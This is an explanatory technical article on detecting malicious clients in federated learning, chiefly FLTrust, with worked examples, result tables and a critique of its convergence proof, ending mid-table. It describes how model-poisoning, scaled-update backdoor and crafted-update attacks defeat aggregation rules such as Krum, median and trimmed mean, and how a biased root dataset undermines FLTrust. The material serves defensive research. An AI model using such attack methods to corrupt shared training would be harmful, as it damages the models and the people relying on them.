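# Detecting malicious clients in federated learning with FLTrust and FLAME

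## Federated learning and clients that send harmful updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many separate clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, without collecting that data. Each client trains a copy of the shared model on its own data and sends only the resulting change to the model to a central server, which merges the changes. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is good training data but much of it is private. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, describe two kinds of deployment. In cross-device systems, such as the one that trains next-word prediction for Google's Gboard keyboard, there are thousands to billions of devices, and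 the server picks a small fraction of them for each round of training. In cross-silo systems there are at most about a hundred clients, usually large organisations, and all of them take part in every round.

Because the server never sees the training data, it cannot check how a client produced its update. An attacker may add fake clients or take over real devices. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) and *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) each propose a defence that the server can run against such clients.

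### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds. The server sends the current global model w, which is a long list of numbers (its parameters), to the clients taking part. Client i starts from w and runs stochastic gradient descent on its own dataset Dᵢ, making many small corrections that each reduce the error on a handful of examples. It ends with a local model wᵢ and sends the server the difference, its update:

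gᵢ = wᵢ − w

The server combines the updates into a single vector g and moves the global model by it:

w ← w + α g

Here α is a step size that the server chooses. Nearly everything that separates one federated method from another lies in how the server computes g. In federated averaging, the rule that McMahan and colleagues introduced, g is a weighted mean:

g = Σ (|Dᵢ| / N) gᵢ

where |Dᵢ| is the number of examples client i holds and N is the total across clients. The weights are themselves a weak point. The server has only the client's word for |Dᵢ|, and a malicious client can overstate it, so Nguyen and colleagues give all n clients the same weight, 1/n.

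Honest updates differ because honest clients hold different data. When each client's examples are a random draw from one common pool, the data are IID (independent and identically distributed). In practice, the data are non-IID because one person's photographs or messages do not represent everybody's. McMahan and colleagues allow for the possibility that the error on one client's data is an arbitrarily bad guide to the overall error. Researchers simulate non-IID data with public image datasets. In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) divide the clients into as many groups as there are labels. They send an example with label l to group l with probability p, and otherwise to another group. With ten labels, p = 0.1 spreads each label's examples evenly across the groups. At their default of p = 0.5, about half of each group's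 examples carry the same label. Differences among honest updates cause much of the difficulty of detection, since a malicious update stands out only if the honest ones are similar.

### How one update takes over an average

An update is a vector, and a vector has a direction and a length. The Euclidean length ‖g‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Cosine similarity compares directions:

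cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

where a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries. The result runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (at right angles) to −1 (opposite). Cosine distance is 1 minus this number. Neither changes if someone multiplies one of the vectors by ten.

Suppose a model has two parameters and is trained by three clients with equal weights. Two honest clients send a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 2). Both have length 2.24, and their cosine similarity is 0.8. A malicious client sends c = (−1, −1) to push the model the other way. The average of the three is (0.67, 0.67), which is shorter than the honest average of (1.5, 1.5) but points the same way, so the attack has only slowed the training. If the malicious client multiplies its update by six and sends (−6, −6), the average becomes (−1, −1), the same update the model would get from c alone. Scaling does not change the direction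 of the malicious update, so its cosine similarity to a is still −0.95. The scaling shows only in its length, which is 8.49, compared with 2.24 for each honest update.

Researchers call a client that may send arbitrary updates "Byzantine". Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if the server uses any fixed weighted sum of the updates, a single client that knows the weights and the other updates can make the result equal any vector it chooses. An attacker without this exact knowledge can still control the result approximately. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) describes an attacker who trains a model with a hidden flaw and scales up its weights by n/η, the number of clients divided by the server's step size. The attacker's model then replaces the global model in a single round, most effectively when training has nearly converged.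 Without the scaling, averaging cancels most of the flaw, and the rest soon disappears from the global model.

### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker can make a client's update harmful through data poisoning or model poisoning. In data poisoning, the attacker alters only the client's training examples and lets the ordinary training code run on them. The standard example is label flipping. Fang and colleagues change label l to L − l − 1, where L is the number of labels, so a handwritten 0 is labeled as a 9. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and sends any vector it chooses. Model poisoning is stronger. Cao and colleagues point out that an attacker can always compute the update that poisoned data would give and send that. Real training, however, cannot produce every vector. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of max(x, y), whose gradient with respect to x is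 0 or 1 whatever the data, so no choice of training examples will make it 50. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026) reports in its review of the field that averaging may also dilute flipped labels until they do little harm.

Attacks also differ in purpose. An untargeted attack tries to make the global model wrong on most inputs. A backdoor attack makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer on trigger inputs, for instance reading a stop sign with a certain sticker as a speed limit, without changing its behaviour on other inputs. The attacker therefore wants both backdoor accuracy and main task accuracy to be high. Backdoor accuracy, which some papers call attack success rate, is the share of trigger inputs that get the attacker's answer, and main task accuracy is the model's accuracy on all other inputs.

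Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or untargeted attacks are the greater concern. Nguyen and colleagues designed FLAME for backdoors because, they argue, a server can defeat untargeted attacks by testing the models that clients upload. Shejwalkar and colleagues think untargeted attacks matter more in practice because small losses in accuracy go unnoticed. A service whose model could have reached 85% accuracy may settle at 78 to 82%, and without a reliable benchmark its owner will assume that is the best it can do. Both views can be right, since testing will reveal a collapse in accuracy but miss a loss of a few points when nobody knows what the score should have been.

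Nguyen and colleagues describe three kinds of backdoored model. Heavy poisoning produces a model that points in a very different direction from the others. Scaling produces one that points in roughly the right direction but is far too long. The third kind is produced when an attacker constrains the training, or shrinks the resulting model, so that it differs little from honest clients' models in direction or length.

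### What the attacker controls and knows

FLTrust and FLAME both assume an honest server. In FLAME, the attacker fully controls the data and software of fewer than half the clients and knows which defence is running. The main tests in FLTrust give the attacker full knowledge, meaning the data and updates of every client in every round as well as the server's aggregation rule. An attacker with partial knowledge sees only what its own clients hold. Fang and colleagues use full knowledge as an upper bound on the threat, since a real attacker is unlikely to see data scattered across everyone's devices. With either level of knowledge, the malicious clients can work together.

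Papers on untargeted attacks and defences also commonly assume that a large share of clients, 20 to 50%, is malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, object that a quarter of Gboard's roughly one billion installations would be 250 million phones. They put the realistic ceiling at 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. At 0.01%, a server that picks 50 clients a round would pick a malicious one about once in 200 rounds. Plain averaging then holds up better than the proof about a single client would suggest. On FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, accuracy fell from 83.4% to 81.4% under data poisoning at 0.1%, and to 73.4% under model poisoning at 0.01%. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this highly robust. Losing ten points to one client in ten thousand still seems worth defending against, and little can be inferred from these figures about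 systems with a few dozen clients, where one malicious client is already several per cent of the total.

### Comparing clients with one another

The first defences replaced the average with a rule that ignores outliers. Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, keeps only one client's update. If there are n clients and at most f are malicious, the server adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and selects the update with the smallest total. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analysed two rules that treat each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle of the values that clients sent. The trimmed mean drops a set number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. The coordinate-wise median of the three vectors above, (2, 1), (1, 2) and (−6, −6), is (1, 1), so the scaled attack fails.

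All three rules need an honest majority, and their proofs also need honest clients to send very similar updates. With 20 malicious clients among 100, the proof for Krum requires honest updates to differ from the true gradient (the direction that best reduces the error) by less than about a thirty-sixth of that gradient's length. When honest updates vary more than that, malicious ones can pass for honest. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which each update is a single number. Three honest clients send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two malicious clients send −4 and −2. The median of all five is −0.1, which came from an honest client but has the opposite sign to the honest average.

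*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that an attacker can do harm by making small changes to many parameters at once, whereas earlier defences had assumed that harm requires large changes. Suppose 24 of 50 clients are malicious. The attacker uses them to estimate the mean and standard deviation of each parameter, then has all 24 send the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. About two honest clients will probably lie above that value, and together with the 24 they form a majority, so the median lands on the attacker's value. Krum fails for a related reason. With so many parameters, every honest update is far from the mean in at least a few, so a malicious update that is slightly off in each can end up nearer to its neighbours. With 20% of clients malicious, the attack cut a model's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, by 50%.

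Fang and colleagues instead tailored updates to each aggregation rule, pushing every parameter in the opposite direction from the one it would have moved in without the attack. Against Krum, the malicious clients send near-copies of one crafted model, so that each copy's nearest neighbours include the others. The table gives the share of test images from MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, that a neural network misclassified when 20 of 100 clients were malicious.

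| Rule | No attack | Label flipping | Crafted updates, partial knowledge | Crafted updates, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.32 |

Krum does worst because it keeps a single update, so an attacker whose update is selected determines the whole model for that round. The other two degrade more slowly here, but on a set of medical images the same attack with partial knowledge raised the figure for trimmed mean from 0.17 to 0.69. Label flipping did far less harm in most of these tests, so success against label flipping alone is weak evidence that a defence works. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) still starts from the same lesson, that a malicious update can have plausible values, distances or directions and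 yet degrade the model.

### Naming, excluding, limiting

"Detecting malicious clients" can mean several things, and a defence may do one without the others. It may identify the malicious clients. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) describes FLDetector, in which the server predicts each client's next update from its past ones, removes the clients whose updates repeatedly fail to match the predictions, and restarts training without them. A defence may instead exclude updates for one round without labelling any client malicious, as Krum does when it discards all but one. Or it may only limit the effect of each update. If the server in the earlier example shortens every update to a length of at most 2.24, then (−6, −6) shrinks to (−1.58, −1.58) and the average is (0.47, 0.47), which points in the honest direction even though the malicious client still takes part.

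FLTrust and FLAME exclude some updates and limit the influence of the rest. Both judge updates separately in each round, so a client whose update the server rejects in one round can send another in the next. Nguyen and colleagues say that FLAME's clustering aims to remove the models with the most impact, since an attacker can make some malicious models arbitrarily hard to detect. A method of this kind can therefore protect the model even if it misses many malicious clients, or make the model somewhat worse by excluding honest ones.

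To judge whether an update is harmful, the server needs something to compare it with. Cao and colleagues attribute the failure of older aggregation rules to the lack of a "root of trust". From the server's side every client could be malicious, so comparing clients with one another gives it no reliable reference. FLTrust provides one by having the server train on a small clean dataset each round and score each client's update by how closely its direction matches that of the server's own update. FLAME still compares clients with one another, but by the direction of their updates, and keeps the dense group that contains more than half of them. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly lists an honest majority as a requirement of FLAME but not of FLTrust, which instead needs clean data at the server.

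## How FLTrust scores clients against the server's own update

In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset that Cao and colleagues call the root dataset. They think a provider can collect this data cheaply, because about a hundred examples can be enough and its own staff can produce and label them. They note that Google has employees type on Gboard for this purpose.

### One round, step by step

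As usual, each client i returns its update gᵢ. Meanwhile, the server runs the clients' training procedure on the root dataset, with the same number of steps, batch size and learning rate, to compute the server update g₀.

The server first compares directions. For each client it computes the cosine similarity with the server update:

cᵢ = cos(gᵢ, g₀)

It turns this into a trust score by replacing negative values with zero:

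TSᵢ = max(cᵢ, 0)

A client whose update points 90 degrees or more away from the server's therefore has no influence in that round. The server then deals with length, rescaling every update to the length of its own:

ḡᵢ = (‖g₀‖ / ‖gᵢ‖) gᵢ

Finally it averages the rescaled updates, with the trust scores as weights, and moves the global model by the result:

g = (TS₁ ḡ₁ + … + TSₙ ḡₙ) / (TS₁ + … + TSₙ)

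These formulas limit the attacker in two ways. The global update g can never be longer than the server update, because it is a weighted average of vectors of length ‖g₀‖. It also lies within 90 degrees of g₀, because every vector with a positive weight does. Its component along the server's direction is ‖g₀‖ times the sum of the squared trust scores divided by the sum of the trust scores, which is always positive. Malicious clients can therefore shorten the step or turn it away from the server's direction, but they cannot reverse it. These limits protect the model only to the extent that the server update is accurate, and that update can point the wrong way if the root dataset is a biased sample.

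### Four clients, worked through

Suppose the server update is (1, 0) and four clients send the updates below.

| Client's update | Length | Cosine similarity | Trust score | Rescaled update | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) | 53% |
| (3, −4) | 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) | 40% |
| (−10, 0) | 10 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) | 0% |
| (0.1, 0.995) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | (0.1, 0.995) | 7% |

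Multiplying each rescaled update by its trust score gives (0.64, 0.48), (0.36, −0.48), (0, 0) and (0.01, 0.10), which add up to (1.01, 0.10). Dividing this by the sum of the trust scores, 1.5, gives the global model's step, about (0.67, 0.07). The step is close to the server's direction and about two thirds the length of the server's update. A plain average of the four original updates is about (−1.53, −0.60), which points backwards because the third client's update is longer than the other three put together.

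The second client's update is five times too long and points well away from the server's direction, which could mean an attack or an honest client with unusual data. FLTrust does not determine which it is, and in either case shortens the update and gives it 40% of the weight. The sideways parts of the first two clients' updates happen to cancel in this round. If they had pointed the same way, the model would have drifted much further from the server's direction.

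### The original tests

Cao and colleagues tested FLTrust on six datasets. Two are versions of the MNIST digits, one IID and one non-IID with p = 0.5. Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and CH-MNIST (tissue images from colorectal cancer patients) have the same non-IID split. The sixth, HAR, consists of motion-sensor readings from the smartphones of 30 people, each treated as one client. There were 40 clients for CH-MNIST and 100 for the other image datasets. They trained small models, using a simple convolutional network for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression for HAR, and a 20-layer network for CIFAR-10 and CH-MNIST.

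By default, 20% of the clients were malicious and the root dataset held 100 examples. In each round, every client took one training step, and training ran for 1,000 to 2,500 rounds. Four of the five attacks were untargeted: label flipping, the attacks that Fang and colleagues designed against Krum ("Krum attack") and against trimmed mean and median ("Trim attack"), and an adaptive attack that Cao and colleagues designed against FLTrust. The fifth was a backdoor attack in which each malicious client multiplied its update by the number of clients.

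The table gives the share of test examples that the final model got wrong. The "worst" columns give the highest error rate among the four untargeted attacks. The last column gives backdoor accuracy under FLTrust.

| Dataset | Averaging, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, worst | Trimmed mean, worst | Median, worst | FLTrust, backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.00 |
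| MNIST, non-IID | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| HAR | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.03 |

FLTrust's error rate under attack was never more than 0.04 higher than that of plain averaging without an attack. Krum, which is not in the table, reached an error rate of at least 0.90 on every dataset except HAR. Cao and colleagues also gave Krum and trimmed mean an advantage by supplying the exact number of malicious clients, which FLTrust does not need.

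FLTrust also adds little overhead. On the non-IID version of MNIST, its training error fell as fast as with plain averaging. In each round, the server does one extra training run and one comparison per client. With 100 clients, that is 100 comparisons, while Krum compares all 4,950 pairs. Cao and colleagues also varied the number of clients from 50 to 400, keeping 20% malicious, and FLTrust's error rates stayed close to those of plain averaging without an attack.

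Under plain averaging, the attack reached a backdoor accuracy of 1.00 on non-IID MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and FLTrust reduced it to 0.02 or less. But the attack depends on multiplying the update by 100, and FLTrust's rescaling undoes multiplication by any factor. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well FLTrust handles a backdoor whose update has an ordinary length and a plausible direction.

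The set-up also favored FLTrust in other ways. The root dataset was a random sample from the same pool as the clients' data, so it was as representative as a hundred examples can be. With one training step per round, an update is the gradient on one small batch multiplied by the learning rate. Clients that take many steps on non-IID data before reporting back can drift further apart, which would probably lower honest clients' trust scores.

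### What each part contributes

Cao and colleagues also tested FLTrust on the non-IID version of MNIST, changing or removing one part at a time. The figures are again error rates, including in the backdoor column, where they measure damage to the main task.

| Version | No attack | Label flipping | Krum attack | Trim attack | Adaptive attack | Scaled backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root dataset only, no clients | 0.21 | – | – | – | – | – |
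| Negative scores kept | 0.28 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| No rescaling | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Only long updates rescaled | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Server update included in the average | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| Complete FLTrust | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.05 |

The first row shows why a server with clean data still needs the clients. A model trained on the hundred root examples alone gets 21% of digits wrong. Training with the clients as well, a fifth of them malicious, cuts that to 5 or 6%.

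Setting negative scores to zero matters most. A negative weight would flip a reversed update and make it useful, but it would also shrink the sum of the scores, which the server divides by. If the server kept the score of −1 for (−10, 0) in the example, the scores would add up to 0.5 instead of 1.5, and the global model would move by (4.02, 0.20), six times as far as before. If a second malicious client sent the same update, the scores would add up to −0.5 and the model would move backwards, by (−6.02, −0.20). An attacker can thus reverse the training by controlling the divisor. In the tests, the version that kept negative scores did badly even without an attack, at 0.28, and under every untargeted attack it did no better than guessing among ten digits.

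Rescaling made a large difference against only one attack, the scaled backdoor attack. Without rescaling, that attack raised the model's test error rate to 0.94, though backdoor accuracy stayed low at 0.08. Removing rescaling made the other attacks barely more effective.

FLTrust lengthens short updates as well as shortening long ones, and the lengthening is harder to justify. Cao and colleagues reason that attackers tend to send long updates, so short ones are more likely to come from honest clients, and lengthening them reduces the attackers' share of the average. Their evidence for this is thin. When the server shortened long updates but left short ones alone, the error rate was 0.06 throughout, against 0.05 or 0.06 for the complete method, a difference of at most one image in a hundred on a single dataset. Lengthening can also magnify noise. An update of (0.08, 0.06) counts as much as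 one of (0.8, 0.6), so if the model already fits an honest client's data and the client's update is mostly noise, that noise is magnified. However, rescaling both long and short updates prevents an attacker from gaining anything by changing an update's length, so the attacker controls only its direction.

FLTrust leaves the server update out of the average because its trust score would give it too much weight. Its cosine similarity with itself is 1, the highest possible score, so it would outweigh every client even though it comes from a small dataset that may not match the clients' data. In the example above, it would take 40% of the total weight and pull the result to (0.80, 0.04). Cao and colleagues found that including it raised the error rate to between 0.07 and 0.10 in most tests, which fits this explanation. Under the adaptive attack, however, the error rate reached 0.94. A small root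 dataset does not obviously explain that result, since an extra honest vector with the top score ought to dilute an attack.

### How many malicious clients FLTrust tolerates

Since FLTrust does not depend on an honest majority, Cao and colleagues raised the share of malicious clients on non-IID MNIST to 95%. Krum's error rate reached 0.90 with 10% of clients malicious, under the attack designed for it. The error rates of trimmed mean and median passed 0.85 with 40% malicious. According to the paper's text, FLTrust tolerates up to 90% malicious clients under both the existing attacks and the adaptive one, and the scaled backdoor attack still failed at 95%.

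That claim sits uneasily with the results for the adaptive attack on all six datasets. There, the share of malicious clients at which FLTrust still matched averaging without an attack was as follows:

- over 60% on IID MNIST
- up to 60% on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10
- over 40% on non-IID MNIST and CH-MNIST
- up to 40% on HAR

The text gives 90% for the same dataset, non-IID MNIST. "Over 40%" does not strictly contradict that, but it would be an odd way to describe 90%, and the paper's abstract also gives only 40 to 60%. The lower range is safer to rely on, since an attacker who knows that the server runs FLTrust has no reason to use an attack made for Krum. Even 60% is a larger share of malicious clients than any majority-based rule is guaranteed to withstand.

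A large enough majority of malicious clients can still do harm, because the server divides each trust score by the sum of all the scores, so only their relative sizes matter. Suppose 90 malicious clients each score 0.1 and ten honest clients each score 0.4. The malicious scores add up to 9 and the honest ones to 4, so the malicious clients hold 69% of the weight.

Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, independently tested FLTrust on an image model that had already learned to recognise sketches. Ten clients with non-IID data continued training its last layer, and the root dataset held 1,000 of the earlier training images. Malicious clients planted a backdoor by poisoning their data, without scaling their updates. With three malicious clients, backdoor accuracy fell from 21.9% under plain averaging to 1.8% under FLTrust, and with five it fell from 31.3% to 4.0%. FLTrust also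 reduced the success rate of a label-flipping attack from 12.6% to 0.8%, and main task accuracy did not fall measurably.

Rescaling may have contributed to this result alongside the trust scores. The model already classified over 97% of images like those in the root dataset correctly, so the server update was probably small, and FLTrust would have scaled the clients' updates down to the same size. A model that barely changes picks up little of a backdoor and loses little accuracy, but it also learns little from honest clients.

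Perifanis and Pavlidis found that FLTrust gave no protection when all ten clients were malicious. The weights add up to one even if every score is low, and the server update was left out of the average, so the average contained only malicious updates.

### Earlier defences that used data at the server

Cao and colleagues describe FLTrust as the first federated learning method in which the server bootstraps trust for itself. The underlying idea had already appeared in several defences for distributed training, in which the server checked gradients computed by worker machines against clean data it held. The FLTrust paper cites one of these defences, Zeno, but not the two that resemble FLTrust more closely.

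Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, scored each gradient u by testing what it would do to the model x. The server draws a few examples and computes

score = f(x) − f(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖²

where f is the error on those examples, γ is the step size and ρ is a small constant. The first two terms measure how much the step would reduce the error, and the last penalises long gradients. The server averages the gradients with the highest scores and drops the rest. Because it draws the examples after the gradients arrive, an attacker cannot tailor a gradient to them. Zeno needs only one honest worker, but someone has to tell the server how many gradients to drop. If that number is too low, malicious gradients get into the average, and if it is too high the server throws away honest work.

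Fang and colleagues brought a similar check to federated learning as a possible defense against their own attacks. For each client, the server builds the global model with and without that client's update and compares the two models on 100 validation examples. It then removes the clients whose updates most increase the error rate or the loss (a finer measure of error), rejecting as many as it believes could be malicious. The results varied with the aggregation rule. For logistic regression on MNIST, rejecting clients by loss lowered trimmed mean's error rate under attack from 0.23 to 0.12, its level without an attack. Krum's error rate fell only from 0.72 to 0.58, compared with 0.14 without an attack. In some cases the check increased the error rate by removing honest clients. Median's error rate, for example, rose from 0.17 to 0.21 under the Krum attack when the server rejected clients by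 error rate. Several of the same researchers later wrote FLTrust, where they present the trust score as a better use of the same kind of data.

Comparing gradients directly is cheaper than testing models, and it is the approach that FLTrust shares with Cao and Lai, in *Distributed Gradient Descent Algorithm Robust to an Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers*. (This is a different Cao; they presented part of the work at a conference in 2018.) Their server computes a gradient g₀ on a small clean dataset and accepts a worker's gradient g if

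‖g − g₀‖ ≤ ξ ‖g₀‖

where ξ is a constant. It then averages the accepted gradients together with its own. A single test thus covers both direction and length, and it is strict. In one experiment ξ was about 0.27, which rules out any gradient more than about 15 degrees away from the server's. None of the four clients in the worked example would pass. That may suit workers whose data all come from one common pool, as Cao and Lai assumed, but it would shut out many honest clients with non-IID data.

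In a simulated regression task, Cao and Lai's method converged even when 90 of 100 workers sent reversed gradients, and it reached a better result than the server could using only its own data. With 60 such attackers, it reached a given error in 140 rounds, while the server alone needed 300. However, the error bound that Cao and Lai could prove without knowing the number of attackers is no tighter than the bound for training on the server's data alone. They explain that the proof has to cover the case in which every worker is malicious.

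The nearest forerunner is a method that Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, designed for asynchronous training, where the server handles each gradient as it arrives and so has no others to compare it with. The server keeps a gradient v from its own validation data and rescales each incoming gradient g to the length of v, exactly as FLTrust does. It accepts g if

γ (v · g) − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε

where ε is another small constant. Since g and v now have the same length, v · g equals ‖v‖² times their cosine similarity c, and the condition simplifies to

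c ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖²

Zeno++ also tests cosine similarity, but uses it only to accept or reject an update. With the published settings, ρ/γ is 0.02, which puts the threshold at or just below zero unless v is very short. FLTrust instead weights each update by its cosine similarity, so a doubtful update counts for little.

On CIFAR-10, Zeno++ still made progress when eight of ten workers sent reversed gradients at ten times their length, but it also rejected about half of the honest gradients. Asynchrony explains some of these rejections, since a worker's gradient and the server's can both be several steps out of date. The rejection rate is still a concern for any method that relies on direction, because honest workers should easily pass such a loose threshold.

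*ByGARS* (Regatti, Chen and Gupta, 2020) appeared some months before FLTrust and came closest to its graded weights. The server gives each worker a reputation score and weights the worker's gradient by it. In the faster version, the score is a running average of the inner product between the worker's gradient and one that the server computes on auxiliary data. The score therefore carries over from round to round, whereas FLTrust computes a new one each round. Scores can also be negative, so a worker that always reverses its gradient ends up with a negative weight, which undoes the reversal. In one test on CIFAR-10, the model kept learning with one honest worker and seven attackers of five different kinds.

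Negative weights can work in ByGARS but fail in FLTrust for two reasons. First, ByGARS does not divide by the sum of the scores, so an attacker cannot flip the whole update by making the divisor negative. Second, the convergence proof for ByGARS assumes that each malicious worker multiplies its honest gradient by a random factor whose distribution stays the same throughout training. An attacker who behaves honestly until its score is high and then turns malicious would break that assumption. Under FLTrust, earlier good behaviour does not raise a client's score.

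## What the root dataset must contain and what has been proved from it

FLTrust judges every client against a server update computed from the root dataset, so a flaw in that dataset distorts every trust score. Cao and colleagues therefore require clean examples whose distribution is not too far from that of the clients' combined data, and they assume that a provider can afford to collect them. They measured how many examples the server needs and how far their distribution can differ from the clients', but they only argue for their assumptions about cleanliness and cost.

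### Clean examples

FLTrust has no second check that could catch a bad server update. In the worked example, the four clients sent the updates (0.8, 0.6), (3, −4), (−10, 0) and (0.1, 0.995). If poisoned root data reversed the server update from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), all the cosine similarities would change sign. The client that sent (−10, 0) would then have a trust score of 1, the other three would score zero, and the global model would move by (−1, 0), as the attacker wanted.

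Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not be robust to a poisoned root dataset. They say poisoning could happen if the provider collects the data from the Internet or an insider tampers with it. Having the provider's own staff create the examples avoids poisoned data from the Internet but does little about insiders. Cao and colleagues did not test a partly poisoned root dataset, so it is unclear whether five wrong labels in a hundred would matter.

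### How many examples

On non-IID MNIST, Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples. Increasing it beyond the default of 100 only slightly lowered FLTrust's error rate under attack and its backdoor accuracy.

This test used one easy dataset, and later researchers have tended to use more data. *Divergence-Based Adaptive Aggregation for Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2026) proposes a method that also takes its reference direction from a root dataset, with 3,000 examples by default. The paper describes that size as consistent with the literature and cites FLTrust, which used 100. Having staff write and label 3,000 examples is much more work than 100, especially where labelling takes expertise, as it does with tissue images.

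### Data like the clients' data

To test root datasets that don't match the overall training data, Cao and colleagues drew a chosen share of the examples from one class and the rest evenly from the others. They call this share the bias probability. With ten classes, a bias probability of 0.1 means no bias. At 0.6, a root dataset of 100 examples has 60 from one class and four or five from each of the others.

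Each cell below gives FLTrust's error rate without an attack, then its error rate under the adaptive attack with 20% of clients malicious. "No bias" means a value of 0.1 for most datasets, 0.125 for CH-MNIST and 0.17 for HAR, which have fewer classes.

| Dataset | No bias | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.08 | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.05 / 0.90 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.90 |
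| Fashion-MNIST | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.12 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.90 | 0.16 / 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.18 / 0.20 | 0.18 / 0.27 | 0.21 / 0.68 | 0.90 / 0.90 |
| HAR | 0.04 / 0.05 | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.06 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.48 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.10 / 0.13 | 0.11 / 0.14 | 0.13 / 0.89 | 0.13 / 0.89 |

The attack does little damage up to a root dataset bias of 0.4, except on CIFAR-10. At 0.6 it ruins the model on three of the six datasets, and at 0.8 on all six. Without an attack, the error rate at a bias of 0.6 is at most 0.04 higher than with an unbiased root dataset, so a provider would see almost no sign of the weakness before being attacked.

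The adaptive attack is not always the most damaging. On IID MNIST at a bias of 0.6, it raised the error rate to 0.12, while the Krum attack raised it to 0.89. The scaled backdoor failed at every bias up to 0.8, with a backdoor accuracy of at most 0.06.

The collapse probably occurs because the server uses so few examples of the minority classes. On most of these datasets, it computes each update from a batch of 32 root examples. At a bias of 0.8, such a batch contains on average 0.7 examples of each of the nine other classes, so in many rounds the server update carries no information about several of them. Honest clients learning those classes then get low scores.

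The loss can appear at a lower bias on other data. *XFED* (2026) reports that FLTrust's accuracy without an attack on Purchase, a dataset of shopping records, fell from 73.9% at a bias of 0.1 to 68.5% at 0.5 and 60.2% at 0.9. The model also became more vulnerable to poisoning.

All of these tests change only the class proportions. In the original experiments, the individual images still came from the clients' pool. A real provider's examples would probably differ in other ways too, for instance because its employees write digits differently from its customers or its hospital uses a different scanner.

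### The convergence theorem

Cao and colleagues also offer a proof. Let w* be the model with the lowest expected error F, and let wᵗ be the global model after t rounds. They claim that FLTrust brings wᵗ close to w* whatever the number of malicious clients, under these conditions:

- F is strongly convex: it is shaped like a bowl, with a curvature of at least μ in every direction.
- The gradient of F changes at a rate of at most L, which means that the curvature is never more than L. Hence μ ≤ L.
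- The gradients of single examples are random but rarely extreme.
- The clients' datasets and the root dataset are independent samples from one distribution.
- Every client takes one training step per round.

The result is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

‖wᵗ − w*‖ ≤ (1 − ρ)ᵗ ‖w⁰ − w*‖ + 12αΔ₁/ρ

where

ρ = 1 − (√(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 24αΔ₂ + 2αL)

Here α is the learning rate. Δ₁ and Δ₂ bound how far the gradient on the root dataset can be from the true gradient, and both shrink as the root dataset grows. If 1 − ρ lies between −1 and 1, the first term shrinks to zero as training continues, leaving the model within 12αΔ₁/ρ of the best one.

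That condition can never hold, and the reader can check this with a calculator. The proof fixes the learning rate at α = μ/(2L²). Write k for μ/L, which lies between 0 and 1. Then 2αL equals k, and the factor that multiplies the distance in each round is

1 − ρ = √(1 − k²/4) + k + 24αΔ₂

The last term cannot be negative, so the factor is at least √(1 − k²/4) + k:

| k = μ/L | √(1 − k²/4) | Smallest possible factor |
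|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99999 | 1.010 |
| 0.1 | 0.999 | 1.099 |
| 0.5 | 0.968 | 1.468 |
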